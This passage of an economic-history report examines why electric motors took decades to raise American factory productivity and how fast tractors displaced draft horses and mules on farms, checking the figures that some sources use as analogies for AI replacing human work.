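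The table probably overstates electricity's share of the work, because unit drive required so much spare motor capacity. If each horsepower of electric motor did half as much work as a horsepower of steam or water, for example, electricity did about 65 percent of the work in 1929 rather than 78 percent. No one collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed power. Devine inferred from engineering debates, machine design, the growth of utilities and the falling average size of motors that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

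### David's explanation for the delay

Adapting a complaint about computers, David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He argued that a general-purpose technology raises measured productivity only once a large part of the economy has reorganised around it, and that American factories reached that point in the 1920s.

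The timing fits the national figures. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Devine's figures show that output per hour of work rose 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, after rising 87 percent in the previous forty years.

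David and Wright trace much of the delay to old equipment that still worked. Manufacturers had already paid for their steam engines, shafts and the buildings designed around them, so replacing all this made sense only if the savings from electricity exceeded the full cost of a new plant. Many owners instead added motors to their existing plants and got only some of the benefit. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, firms built new plants designed for unit drive.

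Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which was practical for a large firm but difficult for a small one. Regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, as the companies built large steam-turbine power stations and linked them over wider areas. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of motor capacity.

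Manufacturers also lacked know-how. In the 1890s most saw electricity as a way to bring power to the factory, not as a reason to rearrange the factory. David and Wright add that firms needed new ideas about how to divide tasks and products. Some utilities tried to supply this expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to design and install the systems free of charge.

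British factories provide a partial test of how much know-how mattered. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after large regional networks had spread in the United States, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think British firms caught up quickly because they could copy a system others had already worked out. Yet British manufacturing productivity grew only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, which was faster than the 0.6 percent a year before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s.

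Electrification was not the only cause of the American productivity surge, and David and Wright do not claim it was. Wages in American industry, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time. Damron cites growth-accounting studies that attribute a quarter to a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electricity.

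### Industries near hydroelectric plants

David's argument implies that much of the gain from electricity should have reached factories only after a delay. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with census tables for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap electricity before others did. The study classed a county as close if it had a plant of at least 1,000 horsepower within 70 kilometres in 1912. It also ranked industries by how much power each used per unit of output in 1890, before most factories had electricity.

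They then compared the differences between industries across counties. Flour milling used a lot of power, and suppose cigar making used very little. If cheap electricity raised productivity, output per worker in flour milling should have risen more, relative to cigar making, in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties far from one. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helped an industry throughout the country, such as a new milling process, and anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good harbour.

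By 1900, being near a power plant had raised labour productivity by about 4 percent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th. The difference grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no difference in 1880, before the plants existed. Factories that gained also came to have more capital per worker and a wider variety of occupations, and these changes began within about ten years of electricity's arrival. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the high price or absence of electricity, not the need to reorganise production.

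The results for 1920 are more reliable than those for 1900. The 1900 estimate relies on a 1912 map of plants, and some of those plants may not have existed in 1900. When the economists used only counties that already had a large plant in 1900, the estimates became much less precise, and gains appeared only by 1920. The census recorded electricity use by industry and city only in 1920, so the economists had to infer it from location for other years. Their sample covers a third to a half of American manufacturing, all in or around sizeable cities.

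The 1920 estimates imply that a 1 percent increase in electric horsepower per unit of output raised labour productivity by 1.5 percent. That is too much to expect from motors alone, since power was such a small part of costs. Being near a power plant may have helped in other ways the industries that used a lot of power, or the estimate may be imprecise.

The effects on workers depended on firm size. In industries and places where firms were small, output and employment grew, but productivity did not clearly improve until 1940. Where firms were large, productivity rose quickly with little or no growth in employment. The economists suggest that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as higher profit margins. They had no data on prices or quantities, so they used firm size as a stand-in for competition. In places that gained, the share of low-skilled production workers in the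 workforce also rose, and the share of skilled craftsmen fell.

### North Carolina's mills

Damron could study individual factories because North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing published a return for each one. The cotton mill records cover 714 mills between 1905 and 1926. In 1905, 5 percent of the mills used electricity and 82 percent used steam. By 1926, 83 percent used electricity and 17 percent steam. The change took about two decades, despite starting later than in the country as a whole.

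Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it adopted electricity, rather than comparing electric mills with steam mills, because well-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify. He used other mills in the same years to remove general trends. Electricity raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Output data exist only from 1912 to 1926, so most of this gain must have arrived within a few years. The method cannot rule out that mills electrified just as their prospects were improving for another reason, such as a new manager, but a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would adopt.

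Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced about 1 percent more than mills with none, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This supports David's point about old equipment, but it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after result because it compares different mills.

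Electricity did not change the number of workers at a mill. The highest-paid men earned about 4.5 percent more after their mill electrified and the highest-paid women about 3 percent more, but the lowest-paid workers gained nothing. Damron suggests that better layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials. He also followed 1,140 factories in other industries from 1915 to 1920. Those that electrified raised output per worker by about 25 percent and average wages by about 17 percent. Labour's share of output fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Comparisons between different factories in these industries give larger effects, but Damron's text gives a productivity difference of over 30 percent while his table implies about 70 percent.

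Despite these gains, many owners waited to electrify. Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, as were factories owned by corporations, mainly because corporations had invested more capital. Mills that ran on water power, which cost little once the wheel was in place, were slower to switch than steam mills. New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electricity. This also explains why purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills in 1929 but only 41 percent in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

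### Fast for a factory, slow for the country

A new technology raises national productivity only in proportion to how many firms use it. Between 1899 and 1909, the electric share of factory power rose by 20 percentage points. If the factories that electrified in that decade made 20 percent of output, and each became 10 percent more productive on electrifying, manufacturing productivity would have risen by 2 percent over the decade, or 0.2 percent a year. An effect that small would have been almost impossible to detect in national statistics, even though each factory's gain was immediate.

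When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries that used a lot of power with others across the country, their data showed gains from electricity only in 1930, as in older studies, but the gains appeared decades earlier once they took location into account. The claim that factories took forty years to profit from electricity is therefore accurate for the national statistics but misleading about factories that had it. Most of the wait was for affordable power and for old plants to wear out or lose their advantage.

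By the same arithmetic, electrification explains little of the boom of the 1920s. The electric share rose by 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. Even if each newly electric factory had become 25 percent more productive, as Damron's linked factories did, manufacturing productivity would have risen by only about 6 percent. It rose by more than 60 percent. Some of the difference came from factories that already had motors and switched to unit drive, but on Damron's figures for partly electric mills, this would add only a few points.

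Growth accounting estimates of electricity's role are much larger, at a quarter to a half of the decade's growth. This may be because comparisons between factories miss any benefit that reached all of them, such as better machine tools or cheaper materials from electrified suppliers. Growth accounting may also attribute to electricity the effects of other changes at the time, including the assembly line and the shortage of cheap labour.

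## How fast draft horses left American farms, 1910 to 1960

Farmers kept using old equipment that still worked, just as factory owners did with their steam engines. American farms had nearly 27 million horses and mules at the end of the First World War and still had about 3 million in 1960, when tractors supplied almost all the pulling power. Jones describes a much faster decline, which matters for AI forecasts because he uses the horses' two decades as the slow case.

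### The horse story from Leontief to Jones

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses to criticise labour productivity as a statistic. Labour productivity is output divided by the number of workers. Dividing a constant harvest by a shrinking number of horses makes the "productivity" of horses rise every year, even though they are less worth keeping each year.

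In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief warned that human labour would lose its central place in production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors, because machines could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He argued that lower wages could delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but only temporarily, because tractors kept improving and horses still had to be fed. He did not say when or how fast this would happen.

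In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the number of horses and mules fell "nearly 88 percent" in just over half a century, from more than 21 million in 1900 to three million in 1960. Those two counts give a fall of about 86 percent over sixty years. A fall of 88 percent requires a starting point of about 25 million, which is closer to the later peak. They also wrote that Leontief had missed important differences between horses and people, including that people can own capital, vote and revolt. But Leontief wrote in 1979 that human beings are not horses because they can reason and vote, and he joked in 1983 that if horses could have voted, they could have got Congress to pay for their pasture.

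Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compared horses with his own job in a talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and posted on his site that December. He says that engines improved by 20 percent a decade for two centuries, and that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Anthropic's model Claude began answering some of them in December 2024, and six months later Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less.

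### What the counts show

The Department of Agriculture counted horses and mules on farms every year. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives 19.1 million for 1930 and 14.5 million for 1940, and his figures imply 7.8 million for 1950, a fall of 59 percent in twenty years. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the animals' pulling power fell by 53 percent over the same period.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms, millions | Animal power, million horsepower | Tractor power, million horsepower | Tractors' share of power |
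|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 87.7% |
| 1960 | under 3 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 96.6% |

The 90 percent figure does not hold for horses alone either. Even if all 19.1 million animals in 1930 had been horses, a 90 percent fall would have left only 1.9 million horses in 1950, and the other 5.9 million animals would have been mules. But in 1950, 39 percent of farms reported horses and only 21 percent reported mules. Adding the horses that still worked in cities, perhaps half a million in 1930, makes little difference.

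Horse numbers did fall by almost 90 percent, but that took from 1918 to 1960. Jones also says that there were 25 million horses in 1920 and that 93 percent of them had disappeared "not very long after". That would leave 1.75 million, and farms still had more than that in 1960.

The decline was fairly gradual in absolute terms. Farms lost between 6 and 7 million animals in the 1920s (26% of the herd), 4.6 million in the 1930s (24%) and 6.7 million in the 1940s (46%). The percentage was higher in the 1940s than in the 1920s mainly because the herd was smaller. In the yearly counts from 1940 on, the largest drop was 979,000 animals, between the 1946 and 1947 counts.

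Sources give different dates for the horse's peak because they count different animals. The total on farms, including colts, peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Animals aged three and over, the ones old enough to work, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. We would expect this gap when breeding slows, because fewer foals reduce the total at once, while colts already born keep joining the working herd for a few more years. City horses peaked before either date. Csorba starts his account in 1920, which he calls near the all-time peak, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee start in 1900, when the herd was still growing. The decline therefore looks longer or shorter depending on the starting date.

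The later counts also include animals that did no farm work. A 1956 survey found that 15 percent of the remaining horses and mules did no work or were only ridden. By January 1999 the country had 5.3 million horses and similar animals. More than 3.2 million of them lived on farms, a larger number than in 1960. Almost all were kept for recreation.

### The tractor's share of farm power

Olmstead and Rhode's horsepower estimates imply a 10-90 lag of about 32 years, assuming that tractors' share followed a logistic curve toward 100 percent. Tractors supplied 10.8 percent of combined tractor and animal power in 1920 and 96.6 percent in 1960, so the ratio of tractor to animal power rose from 0.121 to 28.4. The natural logarithm of that ratio rose by 5.46 in forty years, from −2.11 to 3.35. That gives a logistic growth rate, b, of 0.136 a year, and the lag is 4.39 / b. On this curve tractors passed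 10 percent in 1919, 50 percent in 1935 and 90 percent in 1951 or 1952.

The curve was fitted only to the end points, so the years in between test it. It predicts a tractor share of 32 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940 and 88 percent in 1950. The actual shares in 1940 and 1950 were almost exactly as predicted, but the share in 1930 was already 40 percent. Tractors spread unusually fast in the 1920s, at a rate that implies a lag of 26 years, and unusually slowly in the 1930s, when the Depression cut tractor sales, at a rate that implies a lag of 43 years. A forecaster who fitted the curve in 1930 would have expected tractors to reach 90 percent by about 1945, some six or seven years too early.

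Thirty-two years is a little longer than the lag of about 26 years for electric motors in factories, and it understates how long the animals stayed. Total pulling power on farms grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, while the harvested acreage hardly changed, so much of the tractor's share came from adding power rather than from replacing horses. In 1940 tractors supplied 65 percent of the power, but the animals still provided 65 percent as much horsepower as they had in 1920.

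### Farms that kept both

The biggest farms bought tractors first, so the share of farms with a tractor was far lower than the tractor's share of farm power. In 1940, 23 percent of all farms had a tractor, compared with more than 76 percent of farms that produced $6,000 to $10,000 worth of goods a year. The table, from Olmstead and Rhode, groups farms by the kinds of power they had, starting in 1940.

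| Year | Animals, no tractor | Both | Tractor, no animals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 53.0% | 18.6% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| 1945 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 26.8% |
| 1950 | 30.5% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| 1954 | 17.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% | 24.7% |

Four-fifths of the farms that had adopted tractors by 1940 still kept draft animals. In the northern plains and the western Corn Belt, more than half of all farms had both tractors and draft animals in 1945. Olmstead and Rhode consider this an important stage between the all-horse farm and the all-tractor farm, and they attribute it mostly to early tractors being unable to do every job. Many of the farms with neither probably hired contractors, although some were part-time farms that needed little power.

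Horses kept some field jobs longer than others. In 1941 tractors had about two-thirds of the horsepower, but horses still pulled the planters on roughly four-fifths of the corn and cotton acreage and the mowers on about three-quarters of the hay. They pulled the drills on only 40 percent of the acreage sown with grain drills. By 1956 the horses' shares had fallen to 12 percent for planting, 5 percent for mowing and 2 percent for drilling. These acreage shares come from multiplying Csorba's published counts of machines for each kind of power by the average acreage each machine covered.

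A logistic curve through the two dates gives each of these jobs a 10-90 lag of 16 to 20 years. Two surveys are weak evidence for a curve, and the 1941 planter figures cover slightly different machines from those of 1956. Still, the result suggests that a single farm job switched to tractors in about half the 32 years that all farm power took. Farm power as a whole took longer because the jobs started switching at different times, with drilling well ahead of planting.

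The work done by horses also declined faster than the number of horses. Between 1941 and 1956 the acreage that horses planted fell by about 90 percent, and the acreage they mowed or drilled by about 95 percent, while the number of horses and mules fell by 72 percent. Farmers kept animals they seldom used. In 1956 about a third of farms had horses or mules that did at least one day of farm work, and two-thirds of those farms worked them for fewer than ten days that year. Jones's figure of 90 percent in two decades is therefore roughly right for some kinds of horse-drawn fieldwork in the 1940s and 1950s, but not for the number of horses.

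### Colts, stallions and "Dobbin's q"

Farmers and breeders had shifted away from horses long before this, as their purchases and breeding show. Olmstead and Rhode treat a horse as equipment that takes about three years to build. They added up all the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year, from tractors and young animals. From the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30 percent of the total, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933, when their share was higher.

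The mix of all the power on farms lagged the mix of new power by roughly twenty years. Based on interpolation between census years, animals' share of all farm power fell to 30 percent in about 1942 and to 15 percent in about 1948. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for new power use belt horsepower, which measures what a tractor can deliver to a stationary machine, and the census-year figures use the pull at the drawbar. A tractor's belt horsepower is higher than its drawbar horsepower, which makes its early lead in new power look somewhat larger.

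Olmstead and Rhode adapted Tobin's q, a ratio from finance named after the economist James Tobin, to explain the breeders' decisions. Tobin's q is the market price of an asset divided by the cost of making another one. Making more is profitable when the ratio is above one, but buying an existing asset is cheaper when it is below one. Their version, which they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q" after the traditional name for a farm horse, is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising a colt.

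Suppose raising a colt to working age costs $100 and a grown horse sells for $120. The ratio of price to cost is 1.2, and a farmer with a mare should breed her. If the price drops to $80, the ratio is 0.8, and nobody has a reason to raise a colt, because a farmer who needs a horse can buy one from a neighbour for less. But the horses already alive are as useful as before, and their owners cannot recover the $100. The owners will keep working them as long as the work is worth more than the feed and care. A new machine can therefore stop production of the technology it replaces while existing units stay in use for another fifteen years.

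The raising costs come from a 1912 survey in which government crop reporters estimated the cost of raising a horse from birth to age three. Olmstead and Rhode extended the estimates to 1960 with two cost indexes based on changes in the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. They compared yearly changes in the ratio with yearly changes in the breeding rate, measured as the number of colts per animal. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio went with a fall of about 7 to 9 percent in the breeding rate, spread over the same year and the next three. The ratio accounts for 44 or 62 percent of the variation in breeding, depending on the cost index.

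The ratio and the breeding rate both fell steeply in the early 1920s, but tractors were only part of the reason. The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, as cities were also getting rid of their horses and farm incomes slumped. A fall in breeding does not prove that horses are in permanent decline. Breeders cut back sharply when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, and the herd then grew for another two decades. Breeding picked up again for a few years in the mid-1930s.

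The same turn appears slightly earlier in the stallion registers. Stallions are hard to handle, so keeping one was a specialised business, and only 1.5 percent of farms had one in 1920. In the six important breeding states whose records Olmstead and Rhode collected, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. Licences cost very little in most states, so owners who let them lapse had probably left the trade.

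As fewer foals were born, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. A rising average age is not enough to tell that a technology is being replaced, however. The average tractor also aged, from about 3 years to 8.5 over roughly the same period, because farmers bought few new ones in the Depression.

Low birth rates explain most of the decline in horses before the Second World War. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture estimated that farms needed a million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts a year to maintain the herd, and that breeders were producing half that number. The shortfall of 650,000 a year almost exactly matches the rate at which the herd had shrunk in the 1920s, so farmers hardly needed to get rid of any animals. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6 percent of that year's net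 loss. After the war, slaughter rose to 40 to 50 percent of the yearly loss, mostly for dog and cat food.

Draft animals could have disappeared from farms faster than they did. Replacing 19 million animals with 1.3 million births a year implies an average life of about fifteen years. If breeding had stopped in 1920, the youngest animals would have been about twenty by 1940, well past that average, and probably few would have been left. Farms still had about 14 million that year because farmers kept raising colts, at roughly half the old rate, for jobs that tractors could not yet do well or for farms that could not yet afford a tractor.

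Officials had the birth figures at the time but misread them as a sign of a coming shortage. In the mid-1920s the department published articles under headings such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". If buyers had expected a shortage, they would have paid more for young horses, but prices were less than half what they had been ten years earlier.

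## Why farmers took decades to switch to tractors

American farmers kept breeding horses for decades after they could buy a tractor. Ford introduced the first successful small tractor, the Fordson, in 1917, but in 1950 more than half of American farms still had no tractor. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (Levin and Vidart, 2026) lists the explanations economists have offered: early tractors did too few jobs, cost too much or saved too little labour, many farms were too small, farmers could not get suitable loans, and southern landlords hired their workers by the year. Several of these can be true at once, and the evidence for each comes from different regions and decades.

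### Tractors that could plough but not cultivate

According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the steam tractors built from the 1870s weighed more than 30,000 pounds and sank into all but the driest soils. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. By the time of the Fordson, tractors weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds on average and cost less than $1,000. In January 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395.

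These small tractors were good at ploughing, the heaviest job of the year. Ploughing took about 60 percent of the power needed to grow wheat, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that season. A tractor could replace those horses and also pull the existing machines for harvesting grain.

Corn and cotton are row crops, and farmers had to drive between the rows to weed them as they grew. The Fordson tractor was too low to pass over the plants, and its wheels were a fixed distance apart. A 1922 study cited in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) found that fixed-tread tractors of this kind could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. According to the same study, a corn farmer could run the whole farm with five or six horses and needed four to six for the jobs a tractor could not do, so a tractor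 would have let him sell two at most. Corn took up about 40 percent of the country's field-crop acreage, as much as all the small grains together.

Manufacturers knew that corn farmers wanted a more versatile machine, but an engineer at International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, recalled that hardly anyone knew how to start building one. The company had begun work on one by 1919. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, but the president kept it going with special funds. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, went on general sale in 1925. It stood high off the ground and had adjustable wheels, so it could cultivate growing corn as well as plough and harvest. Ford had no such project, and left the tractor business in 1928.

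Other companies copied the Farmall quickly. John Deere brought out its version in 1928 and Allis-Chalmers in 1930. The four leading manufacturers built about 759,000 fixed-tread tractors and 146,000 general-purpose ones from 1925 to 1930, then 167,000 fixed-tread and 816,000 general-purpose ones from 1931 to 1940. The exact timing of the shift is less certain. Olmstead and Rhode put general-purpose models at 38 percent of sales in 1935, while Gross counts them as more than 85 percent of total output from 1933 to 1940.

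After 1922 manufacturers also added a power take-off, a shaft that drives the towed machine directly from the engine. In 1927 they added a power lift, so farmers no longer had to raise the implement by hand at every turn. Rubber tyres followed in 1932 and let tractors haul loads, a job horses had done until then. Within six years, 95 percent of new tractors had them. White dates the settled design to about 1938, so for two decades after the Fordson, farmers were choosing between horses and a machine that was still changing a great deal.

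### Wheat counties and corn counties

If the early tractor's narrow scope held farmers back, wheat growers should have bought tractors first and corn growers only after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census data for about a thousand Midwestern counties, comparing growth in the share of farms with a tractor across counties with different crop mixes. Soil and climate largely determine what a county grows, so tractor buying is unlikely to have caused the crop mix.

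From 1925 to 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with 0.4 points more growth in the share of farms with a tractor, while land in corn was not associated with any difference. The pattern reversed from 1930 to 1940. By 1940 the leading corn states, Iowa and Illinois, were within two percentage points of the leading wheat states, North Dakota and Kansas. The result held after Gross controlled for farm size, the number of horses, mortgage debt, distance from dealers, New Deal payments and other differences between counties.

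The 1940 census, which recorded when the newest tractor on each farm was built, gives more direct evidence. These tractors were much more likely to date from before 1930 in wheat counties and from after 1935 in corn counties. Mechanical corn pickers cannot explain the surge in Corn Belt tractors, because only about 10 percent of Iowa farms had a picker in 1940, while the share with a tractor had risen from 29 to 55 percent in ten years.

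Gross offers a simple model of why the versatile tractor came second. In it, the share of farms growing crop *a* that adopt a tractor is

share = F((g + s) × T)

Here g is the tractor's general quality, s is its quality for a given crop, T is the quality of the implements available for that crop, and F rises from 0 towards 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, farmers won't buy even an excellent tractor for a crop that has no implements. Wheat growers already had ploughs and harvesters that a tractor could tow, so manufacturers earned most by improving the tractor for wheat first. General improvements cost more and became worthwhile only after manufacturers had run out of cheaper ones. The general improvements then gave other companies a reason to design implements for corn.

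The evidence for scope as the explanation has two weak points. Between 1920 and 1925, when nearly all tractors on sale were fixed-tread models, adoption grew about as fast in the corn states as in the wheat states. If scope were the only factor, the wheat states would have pulled ahead sooner. Olmstead and Rhode also cite research showing that a wheat farmer's profit from a tractor depended on whether he used a combine, a machine that cuts and threshes grain in one pass. Combines may therefore explain part of the jump in the wheat states after 1925. Gross writes that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms "at any price", which is true of cultivating but overstated for the farm as a whole. By 1930, 29 percent of Iowa farms had tractors, few of which can have been Farmalls.

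Gross calculated that if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country, about 32 percent of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, instead of 25.6 percent. The share in 1940 would have been little different. Two-thirds of Midwestern farms would still have had no tractor in 1930, so the slower spread in corn country explains only part of the delay. Wheat growers' tractors were also limited in scope, since they could not do almost a quarter of the fieldwork.

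### Wages, prices and better tractors

A mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s, after inflation, as it did in the 1940s and 1950s, so price alone does not explain why farmers were less eager to buy one in the 1920s. Manuelli and Seshadri explain the difference without relying on the usual obstacles of scarce credit and small farms. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of tractor, horse, land or labour, and each year they choose the cheapest combination given that year's prices, wages and tractor quality.

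The key equation gives the ratio of tractor services (k) to horse services (h). With its two wage terms combined as W, it is

ln(k/h) = A + 5.46 × ln(cost of horses / cost of tractors) + W

A is a constant. The cost of horses includes the animals, their feed and veterinary care, and the cost of tractors includes fuel and repairs. The elasticity of substitution between tractor and horse services, 5.46, measures how strongly farmers switch when relative costs change. If horses become 10 percent more expensive relative to tractors and the wage terms stay the same, the ratio of tractor to horse services rises by 68 percent.

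Wages mattered because horses needed more labour for the same work. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.7 between tractors and labour but only 1.1 between horses and labour, so when wages rose, farmers with tractors could cut their use of labour more easily. Suppose working an acre with horses costs $2 in wages and $2 for the team, while working it with a tractor costs $1 in wages and $3 for the machine. If wages double, the cost rises from $4 to $6 with horses and from $4 to $5 with a tractor. At an elasticity of substitution of 5.46 between tractor work and horse work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work then rises by a factor of 2.7, even if the tractor has not changed and farmers have not yet found ways to use less labour.

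After inflation, farm wages barely moved from 1910 to 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. In the model, low wages discouraged farmers from buying tractors in the early Depression, and high wages pushed them to buy in the 1940s.

Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and specifications of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much buyers paid for each feature. By this measure, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled from 1920 to 1955, while its price rose only modestly. Treating all tractors as the same machine therefore makes it look as if farmers in the 1920s turned down a bargain.

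Farmers who expect better or cheaper tractors may put off buying one, because the new tractors will reduce its resale value. A farmer who paid $625 for a Fordson at the end of 1921 could have bought a new one for $395 a few weeks later. The economic model includes this loss in the yearly cost of owning a tractor.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely follows the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. The fit in 1910 and 1960 is weaker evidence, because they chose some of the model's parameters to match the ratios of tractors and horses to output in those years. They also adjusted productivity each year so that the model's farm output equalled the real figure. The years in between are a fairer test, as are farm employment and land prices, which they did not fit. The correlation between model and data is 0.73 for employment and 0.67 for land prices.

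They then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model gives about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it gives far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. The paper's abstract calls wages the more important cause, but these experiments, if anything, suggest that quality mattered more.

The model is less accurate for horses. Because wages rose steeply after 1940, it predicts that farmers would get rid of their horses much faster than they did. One likely reason for the error is that the model assumes the amount of horse work is proportional to the number of horses. Farmers kept many horses they seldom used, so the amount of horse work probably fell at a rate closer to the model's prediction.

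Gross objects that a single national measure of quality hides the difference between wheat farms, where the Fordson was useful, and corn farms, where it was much less so. Evidence from the 1930s supports him, since the Corn Belt caught up in that decade, mostly with general-purpose tractors, despite an early collapse in wages. The wage explanation fits the 1940s better. The share of Midwestern farms with a tractor rose from 44 to 71 percent, with the largest gains in counties that grew little wheat or corn. The tractor's design had already settled, but the farm population fell by about a fifth during the war, and even Gross thinks the labour shortage drove these purchases.

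### Farm size, credit and risk

Economic historians before Manuelli and Seshadri usually calculated the smallest farm on which a tractor would pay. For example, if a tractor costs $300 a year more to own than the horses it replaces and saves $3 an acre, it pays on any farm of more than 100 acres. If it saves only $2 an acre, the threshold rises to 150 acres. Most studies found small differences in cost between horses and tractors, so small errors in the data could change the threshold a lot.

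Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, estimated that a tractor was worth buying on Corn Belt farms larger than 100 acres in 1929, but found that only about half of those farms had one. Yet during the Depression, ownership in the region rose from 25 to 40 percent. Clarke attributes farmers' earlier reluctance to buy to problems with finance, and the later rise to the New Deal.

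A farmer with horses grew their feed on his own land, so he could keep working through a year of low crop prices. A tractor required cash for fuel and often for loan payments. *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture* (Clarke 1992) reports that farm loans in the 1920s cost about 6 percent a year, and that only one in twelve ran for more than ten years. After 1933, federal land banks offered loans at 3.5 to 4 percent for thirty to forty years, and private lenders improved their terms to compete. A new federal agency also lent money against crops on terms that set a minimum price for them, which reduced the risk that farmers would be unable to repay their loans.

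Gross doubts that credit was the main obstacle. Farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors in the 1920s, even though lenders there were foreclosing on a very large share of mortgages. By 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car, while 25 percent had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester both lent money to tractor buyers. White argued in earlier work that Clarke also underestimated the improvements to tractors in the 1930s, which would have made them worthwhile on smaller farms.

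The New Deal may have helped spread tractors. In a 2005 conference draft, *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen compared federal spending across counties, trying to correct for the possibility that money went to places where farmers were already more or less likely to buy. Farm loans, public works and relief, and payments for taking land out of production all appeared to raise tractor adoption, although the estimate for the land payments was less precise. Gross's comparison of wheat and corn counties gives much the same result whether or not it accounts for New Deal farm spending. Cheaper credit probably sped up purchases in the 1930s, but it does not explain why corn growers bought later than wheat growers.

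Levin and Vidart provide evidence that caution played some part. They treated each county's mix of crops like an investor's portfolio and estimated how much income its farmers gave up to reduce risk. In counties where estimated risk aversion was one standard deviation higher, farms had 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations fewer tractors for as long as ten years afterwards. Farmers in these counties also bought less fertiliser and fewer trucks but had no fewer draft animals, which suggests that the measure reflects reluctance to take risks on new equipment and not just poverty. On its own, this relationship would account for only a few percent of the differences in tractor numbers between counties.

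Olmstead and Rhode criticise the threshold method for treating farm size as fixed. Many farmers who bought a tractor also bought or rented more land. In one survey of tractor owners in the Dakotas, 44 percent had done so, adding 139 acres on average. A farmer also didn't need enough land to use a tractor fully, because he could plough for his neighbours. Such custom work made up about 44 percent of all ploughing by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909.

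They therefore estimated two equations together, one for the effect of farm size on tractor adoption and the other for the effect of adoption on farm size. The data covered 48 states in eight census years from 1920 to 1959. To separate the two effects, they used factors that should directly affect farm size or adoption, but not both. Land costs and the date of a state's settlement affect farm size, while the prices of tractors and fuel relative to wages affect adoption.

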